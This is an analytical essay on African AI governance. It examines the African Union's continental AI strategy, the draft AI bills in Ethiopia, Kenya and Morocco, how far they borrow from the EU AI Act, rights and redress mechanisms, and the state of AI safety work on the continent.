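Ethiopia and Kenya have draft AI laws, and Morocco has been preparing one, but none had been enacted by mid-2026. The Ethiopian and Kenyan drafts borrow the EU AI Act's central idea of regulating AI systems according to their risk. The Act bans systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk and sets requirements for less dangerous ones based on how risky they are.

Ethiopia's bill is the closest to the EU model. Yilma and Wodajo, who examined the 2025 draft, say it largely follows the EU AI Act's approach, including a set of prohibited systems. The bill also lists criminal penalties. It would make the Ethiopian AI Institute, which drafted it, the regulator. The Institute already develops and markets AI products under a 2022 regulation, so it could end up regulating its own competitors. The AU recommends independent institutions, and the Institute would be far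 from independent, which would be a problem whichever foreign law the bill resembled.

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill went to the Senate in February 2026. It would create an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee and classify AI systems by risk, according to Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). CIPIT describes a debate over whether the bill came too early. The government had barely begun implementing its strategy, and in July it was still collecting public comments on a draft AI policy. The draft proposes a national council to coordinate the field, so Kenya could have two new AI institutions with overlapping jobs if the Senate passes the bill first.

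Morocco's bill would set up a regulatory agency. Yilma and Wodajo note that Morocco had no national AI strategy before the bill, which had not been approved in 2025. In June 2026, Yilma and Mutung'u still listed Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria among countries considering legislation. They identify EU-style risk tiers in the Kenyan and Ethiopian bills but not in Morocco's, so it shouldn't count as a third example of copying the EU.

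### Did the AU send governments to Europe?

Yilma and Wodajo hold the AU partly responsible for this borrowing. They find no clear path from the Strategy to a treaty or soft law, and they think it lacks a coherent vision of what African AI rules should achieve. Governments that want to legislate must therefore look elsewhere for a model. The Strategy itself cites the EU AI Act, a Canadian AI and Data Act and a UK AI Regulation as examples of emerging best practice. Of these, only the EU AI Act was a law that drafters could copy. Yilma and Wodajo point out that Canada had not enacted its bill and the UK had not formally introduced any such regulation.

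Yilma and Wodajo cite the 2014 Malabo Convention as a precedent. It covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime, and they think it treats all three far too briefly. Member states avoided ratifying it for ten years and meanwhile passed national laws modelled directly on EU and Council of Europe texts. Yilma and Wodajo expect the same with AI, because another vague continental text gives governments a reason to look abroad for models.

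The precedent is good evidence that governments will borrow, but much weaker evidence that an AU treaty could prevent it, because they borrowed despite the Malabo treaty. If an AI convention were adopted in 2026 and ratified at Malabo's pace, many member states would still not have ratified it by 2036. A detailed model law might work better, since a ministry could adapt it without waiting for other countries to ratify.

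One of the Strategy's actions is to develop "flexible and adaptable AI regulation and legislation models" for member states to adapt. Yilma and Wodajo don't discuss this action, and it weakens their claim that the AU envisaged no route to legislation. Their underlying complaint still holds, because neither they nor Yilma and Mutung'u trace the Kenyan or Ethiopian bill to an AU model.

The AU recommends "risk-based regulations at national and regional levels", so a bill with risk tiers follows both the continental plan and the EU. Details such as which systems the bill prohibits, who enforces it and whether its obligations suit local companies and regulators would be a better test of whether it copies the EU.

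### Mimicry and outside pressure

In an article for the journal issue that Yilma and Wodajo edited, the legal scholar Jake Effoduh makes the broader criticism that African governments and regional bodies imitate foreign norms, which Effoduh calls "normative mimicry". Effoduh links this imitation to dependent institutions and limited freedom to set policy, and argues that it reproduces existing inequalities of power. The article recommends drawing on Africa's own legal traditions, experience and priorities, with wider public participation.

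In the same issue, George Ogoh, Damian Eke and Bernd Stahl analysed policy documents from Egypt, Morocco, Mauritania, Algeria, Libya and Tunisia, and found that AI governance there was moving closer to European and North American approaches. They also found that these documents didn't match the AU's seemingly more Africa-centred approach. That contrast is hard to reconcile with Yilma and Wodajo's view that much of the Strategy itself follows Western concepts. Perhaps the AU's stated values are more distinctive than its regulatory advice. Either way, the North African findings suggest that governments aren't simply following the AU's guidance.

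Similarity alone doesn't show why a government copied a model, however. The model may look respectable, a donor may prefer it, or the country's companies may need access to a foreign market. On 25 November 2026, the think tank ECDPM published a survey of these pressures, *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni. They examine the "Brussels Effect" (the spread of EU rules beyond the EU), competition between the United States and China, and international AI safety summits. They also stress that the EU's AI Act and data protection law can apply outside Europe. An African company that sells an AI product in the EU may have to comply with the Act regardless of the law in its own country. A similar law at home could save that company work, which is a better reason for a government to borrow EU rules than prestige.

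Okolo and colleagues conclude that effective governance needs data infrastructure, capable institutions, regional coordination and ethical accountability at the same time. Legislation alone would supply little of this. Yilma and Mutung'u point out that many African countries passed data protection laws but either never created the oversight body or gave it too little money to enforce them. They argue that EU-style rules assume well-funded regulators and people who know their rights, and that AI laws could become as aspirational as the strategies before them.

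### Is a non-binding strategy a reasonable start?

The EU also began with strategies. The European Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018 and a coordinated plan that December, after several member states had written their own. The AI Act followed in 2024. On the same schedule, the AU would have until 2030 to produce binding rules, so it would be unfair to call the Strategy a failure in 2026.

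Within countries, the evidence supports this defence. Ethiopia's 2024 policy described itself as a foundation for legislation, and a bill followed. Kenya went from a strategy to a bill in eleven months. Yilma and Wodajo, who wrote in 2025 that they saw no general move from strategy to legislation in Africa, were describing an earlier stage. The comparison with the EU is much weaker for the AU as a whole. The European Commission's December 2018 plan already raised the possibility of filling gaps in EU safety and liability law, and the EU could then pass a binding act. The AU has no equivalent plan or power to pass such an act.

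Soft law also has advantages for a group of 55 very unequal states. A uniform law would be either too demanding for a government without a data protection authority or too weak for Kenya. In its intellectual property report, CIPIT argues that non-binding and imprecise strategies can still set agendas, coordinate institutions and make new norms acceptable before anyone legislates. The poor enforcement of data protection law strengthens this argument, since it shows that binding rules don't guarantee action. But CIPIT also found that African strategies rarely address difficult questions, such as the use of copyrighted work to train AI. The need for flexibility explains why governments should move at different speeds, but not why the AU has published so little that would show whether they are making progress.

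The argument that borrowing helps trade is plausible, because a company working in several countries would rather deal with one set of risk categories than ten, but it has the least evidence so far. COMESA, a trade bloc of 21 eastern and southern African states, says it wants to harmonise AI policies, standards and regulations so that all its members benefit. It began consultations on national strategies in July 2026, starting with Kenya and Zambia (Whitehead, 2026, *COMESA Launches National AI Strategy Consultations Across 21 Member States*). But no African AI law based on the EU's has been in force long enough to show any effect on trade. Shared risk categories would also achieve little if Ethiopia backed them with criminal penalties under a state AI developer and Kenya left them to a commissioner. Kenya belongs to both COMESA and the East African Community, so it may soon have two regional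 AI frameworks to reconcile with the continental one.

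## Does the Strategy deal adequately with rights and with AI's risks?

A government that carried out the whole Strategy would give people better ways to discover and challenge AI systems that harm them, but it would face few new limits on its own use of AI. The safety provisions are less substantial, covering cybercrime, disinformation and military AI but almost nothing on advanced systems that people might lose control of.

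### Assessments, registers and redress

The Strategy's guiding principles promise that AI in Africa will respect every right in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty. The African Union proposes three ways to make this practical:

- Impact assessments, before and after a system goes into use, to find and correct harm. The AU lists this action under gender equality and diversity, and it covers harm to women and vulnerable groups, such as migrants and people with disabilities.
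- The proposed public registers of AI systems, which would also show whom each one may affect and what incidents have occurred.
- The independent oversight institutions, which would also provide redress.

These measures fit together well. Suppose a welfare office introduces an algorithm that wrongly stops payments to some widows. An assessment might catch the fault before launch. If it didn't, the widows could learn from the register that an algorithm was involved and complain to the institution. Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, finds that the AU endorses transparency without working out how to achieve it. The registers are the AU's most specific proposal for this, but it doesn't say who must report a system or what happens when a ministry leaves one out.

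The AU also gives governments a sensible way to start without an AI law. It lists nine kinds of existing law to enforce or amend, including consumer protection, access to information and whistleblower protection. It then suggests where to look for gaps, such as in labour protections for gig workers, standards for government purchases of AI and the approval of AI medical devices.

The Strategy is weakest on the state's own use of AI. It lists policing among the public services that AI could improve and elsewhere warns about unlawful surveillance of citizens, but it gives no test for distinguishing the two. A warning about "unlawful" surveillance offers little protection where the law already gives the police wide powers. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping them find and arrest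 more than 836 suspects, while activists worried about the government's human rights record. The AU's list of governance actions does not ban any use of AI. Ethiopia's draft law would go further by prohibiting a set of AI systems.

### What civil society objected to

Pollicy's *Beyond the good and bad* reports considerable praise for the Strategy, largely because it came in time for Africa to join the global debate on AI. But Pollicy, a feminist technology organisation based in Uganda, was also unhappy with how the AU had written the Strategy. On 22 July 2024, Pollicy, the Media Institute of Southern Africa and the researcher Kristophina Shilongo sent the AU an open letter signed by close to 45 organisations and individuals.

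The AU Commission had held online consultations from 19 to 24 April and accepted written comments until 25 April. The letter's organisers considered six days too short and the process too opaque. Outsiders knew little about what was happening. The letter asked for them to take part in a summit where the organisers expected heads of state to adopt the Strategy, although the Executive Council had endorsed it days earlier. Several people asked the organisers for a copy of the adopted text. The AU had not replied when the organisers wrote about the episode.

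Consultation was limited, but many of the signatories took part in the April sessions. The organisers didn't criticise the Strategy's rights provisions, so their letter is evidence only about the consultation process. It is unclear whether a longer consultation would have changed the provisions.

CIPESA, a digital policy organisation in Kampala, is more worried about what happens after adoption. Writing for CIPESA, Kimumwe finds, as Yilma and Mutung'u do, that many African oversight bodies lack money. Kimumwe adds that some also lack independence because they answer to political appointees instead of parliament. Kimumwe found no dedicated funding for Kenya's AI strategy in the 2026/27 budget, even though Kenya had costed it. Kimumwe mostly discusses national frameworks, but the warning also applies to the redress bodies the Strategy proposes. An unfunded complaints body may be worse than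 none, because the government can point to it as proof that people have a remedy.

Kimumwe also criticises rights frameworks that divide everyone into rights-holders and duty-bearers without explaining what each must do. The Strategy has this problem because it asks the private sector to invest in AI and support datasets and skills, but its call for action gives companies no duty to assess harm or answer complaints.

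### What the African Commission would add

The *Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence*, published in 2025 by the African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights, fills some of these gaps. The African Commission monitors the African Charter and is separate from the AU Commission. It decided on the study in February 2021, over three years before the Strategy, and consulted on it in Kigali in autumn 2024.

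The study asks developers to assess the human rights effects of their systems before deployment, consult the people affected and set up ways for them to complain. The African Commission also discusses the danger that AI surveillance poses to sexual minorities where the law doesn't protect them. The Strategy doesn't name sexual orientation among the grounds on which AI must not discriminate, although its list ends with a general clause that could cover it.

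Its central argument is that guidelines aren't enough for risks this serious and that AI governance needs binding rules. It proposes to get there in four steps:

1. a declaration on AI and human rights in civilian life
2. a declaration on military AI
3. a model law that governments can adapt
4. a framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets general principles and leaves the details to later protocols.

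The African Commission bases the last idea partly on the UN climate convention, which governments later supplemented with the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. The format suits AI because governments could agree on principles now and negotiate rules for matters such as automated decisions once they understand them better. The study also recommends a working group and a special rapporteur on AI, who would investigate violations and raise them with governments.

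The African Commission's legal mandate gives these proposals more potential than the Strategy has, but not much more immediate force. The African Commission relies on Article 45 of the Charter, which allows it to conduct studies, make recommendations to governments and formulate principles on which they may base their laws. Governments don't have to follow these recommendations or principles, but the Charter is binding, and the African Commission hears complaints under it and reviews states' reports. For example, if the African Commission issued a declaration explaining what the right to a fair trial requires when a court uses AI, a complainant could cite it against a government, which nobody can do with the Strategy.

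The model law looks like the most useful step. The African Commission has already produced one on access to information, in 2013, and a model AI law would also supply the legislative models that the AU promised in the Strategy. The convention would take much longer. Kimumwe points out that the AU's protocol on the rights of persons with disabilities, adopted in January 2018, took six years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force. It is unclear how far the African Commission has got with any of the four steps.

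### Is Ubuntu more than a label?

Both texts appeal to Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition that understands people through their relationships with others. Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer on technology and politics, argues that discussions of AI invoke such ethics superficially, though she thinks the Strategy's ethical demand is a step in the right direction. The Strategy's wording supports her criticism. It cites Ubuntu as an example of African values and describes it as respecting the community over the individual, but none of the Strategy's governance actions explains how developers or regulators should apply it. The AU left that to its planned ethics guidelines.

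The African Commission does more, connecting Ubuntu to the duties the Charter places on individuals as well as states. But it too says the first step is to identify which values AI systems should embody.

An appeal to community can weaken rights as well as strengthen them. Ubuntu could support giving a village a say before a company collects its data, but a government could also use "community over individual" to dismiss someone's complaint about surveillance. The African Commission tells states to consider communities' morals and traditional values when they make AI policy, but it also wants them to protect sexual minorities from biased systems, and these instructions will conflict in many countries.

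### What the AU means by safety

The AU defines safe and secure AI as systems that malicious actors can't access and that suffer no data breaches, with any breach found and fixed quickly. This is mostly a definition of security. Segun and colleagues treat safety more broadly, as covering any unintended harm from an AI system, including technical failures and large-scale social effects. Under the AU's definition, a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Hausa would still count as safe if it were protected from hackers and data breaches.

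The AU's list of threats is wider than its definition and includes fraud, child sexual abuse images, gender-based violence, synthetic media that erodes trust in government, and failures in critical infrastructure. The AU also warns that a military AI system could wrongly predict a conflict and then help cause it, as each side responds to the other's preparations. Its main responses are an annual safety conference, a centre of excellence to analyse risks to political systems and infrastructure, and the expert group on peace and security, which now exists.

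For the most powerful systems, the AU relies on its proposed ethics board, which would review research groups' plans for novel, large-scale AI. This is the Strategy's most ambitious safety proposal and probably its least practical. The AU set no threshold for "large-scale" and didn't say whether the board could refuse an application. Foreign companies build most of these systems and have no obvious reason to apply, so the board might review African universities' projects but none of the leading models that Africans use. The board would be more useful if it reviewed how African governments deploy foreign models, since ministries could make its approval a condition of purchase.

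The Strategy mentions existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, in a single recommendation: that the AU Commission lead Africa's participation in global debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks". The AU also wants African-led research on long-term risks to the continent's societies, which could include existential risks. But the chapter on safety never discusses AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

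In September 2024, the ILINA Program, a Kenyan AI safety research programme, published an early critique by G. Chege, *The AU Continental AI Strategy: Concrete Safety Proposals or High-tech Hype?* Segun and colleagues cite it when they observe that the AU recognised disinformation as a risk but put little emphasis on technical measures, such as systems to detect it. This criticism is mostly fair, although the AU did recommend bounty contests and red-teaming, in which outsiders try to find a system's faults. Segun and colleagues still call the Strategy a big step forward, and note that the 2025 Kigali declaration said little about safety.

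### How much safety work is there?

Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) repeats the figure in a discussion of gaps in national strategies and the AU's Strategy. The figure can't reflect the Strategy's effects, because it comes from the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, before the AU endorsed the Strategy.

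The percentage represents 11 of the 41 African countries in the index. A country counted if the researchers found evidence of a government framework, a government action or an initiative by a non-state group, so a single charity's project could be enough. They found no such evidence in the other 30 countries, though some relevant work may have existed there.

The threshold for counting something as evidence was also low. Kenya was the only African country with evidence in all three categories, and one piece of that evidence was a passage in its Digital Masterplan about the need for a future AI plan that would ensure safe systems. If such a passage counts as concrete activity, the 26.8% figure probably overstates how much safety work African governments were doing at the time. The figure also does not cover the two years since the endorsement.

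Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, offer more recent evidence. They read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements from ten governments and the AU, issued between 2023 and 2026, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the AU. They rated each framework on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and its institutional detail. Every framework scored high on development. The safety ratings varied much more:

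| Attention to safety | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

The AU therefore did better than most of its members in the sample. Iluobe and Selvan also gave its public statements a medium-high rating. But they argue that nearly all the attention goes to what they call proximate safety, meaning near-term harms such as disinformation, bias and cybercrime. They found little attention to structural safety, which covers longer-term dangers such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states, weaker democratic control, and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

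These ratings are a rough guide. They are based on thirty-five statements from eleven issuers, about three each, and the paper leaves out some material because of language barriers. The coding relied on judgement, and the paper doesn't report checking whether a second reader would reach the same ratings. The results also aren't entirely consistent, since the paper rates Ethiopia's framework medium-high on safety but groups Ethiopia in the text with the countries that focus much more on adoption and economic opportunity. Still, coding error alone is unlikely to explain the low ratings for six of the thirteen frameworks.

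Iluobe and Selvan's conclusion that structural risks receive seemingly "no attention at all" depends heavily on definitions and is too strong given the AU's text. They include technological dependence and democratic erosion among the neglected issues, but the AU discusses both. It warns that foreign AI could undermine national sovereignty and that manipulation could damage elections, and it wants African investment to secure "sovereign AI capabilities". Their criticism is much more convincing on loss of control over advanced AI, where the AU offers a diplomatic role and possibly some research.

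Much of this criticism comes from a small network. Rachel Adams, the second author of the Segun paper, is listed as a contributor to the Strategy and is also an author of the index behind the 26.8% figure. Two more of the paper's authors, Joanna Wiaterek and Cecil Abungu, had already called for a regional safety task force in Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, written with Chinasa Okolo. They argued there that African leaders pay more attention to bias than to other AI risks. Iluobe and Selvan thank Okolo and another of the Segun authors for comments. Because of this overlap, the researchers' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be, though it doesn't make them wrong.

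### Should poor countries put development first?

The obvious defence of the AU is that its members have more urgent problems. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa shouldn't even be talking about AI while it lacks electricity. On a milder version of this view, AI safety is a luxury, and a health ministry that can't staff its clinics is right to spend its next dollar on nurses rather than on studying hypothetical superintelligence.

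Iluobe and Selvan accept that this has some merit, but give two answers. First, many of the harms, including disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses, are already present. Dependence on foreign technology is also building up now and becomes hard to reverse. Second, the trade-off between safety and development isn't fixed. Large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as important, and they benefit when governments hurry to adopt AI.

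The first answer is strong for everyday harms, though some of the examples are weak. Iluobe and Selvan repeat a claim from Segun and colleagues that altered audio clips and social media bots inflamed ethnic tensions in Kenya's 2022 election. The source given is a BBC article about misinformation over academic qualifications, which seems poor support. The Ghanaian case is better documented, because OpenAI itself reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to try to influence the presidential election. It is unknown whether the attempt changed any votes.

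Jobs are a better example, because the safety risk is also a development risk. Segun and colleagues describe how several English-speaking African countries built industries around outsourced office work, which brings Ghana about $200 million. If AI makes it cheaper for foreign companies to automate that work than to send it to Accra, a government that focused only on adopting AI would have missed a threat to its own growth plan. Many protections against everyday harm are also fairly cheap. Before paying for a system, a ministry can require the supplier to test it in local languages, which also helps the ministry avoid buying something that doesn't work.

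Present harms don't justify spending on structural safety, though, which Iluobe and Selvan say is the area governments neglect most. Their argument about dependence partly justifies it, since a ten-year cloud contract is hard to undo. It gives less reason to spend on preventing AI systems from escaping human control. A single poor country can do little about how an American or Chinese company trains its models, so it is reasonable for Malawi not to have a programme on this.

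It is less reasonable for the AU, because a continental body exists to pool effort across its 55 states, and Iluobe and Selvan themselves say that national governments can't manage structural risks alone. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes. Segun and colleagues propose an African institute to test locally developed models, study risks in the region and represent African priorities abroad. They also want it to evaluate the most advanced foreign models, which would require computing power that few African research groups have. An institute could begin with work that needs less computing power, such as checking whether the safeguards on widely used chatbots work in Swahili, Amharic or Yoruba.
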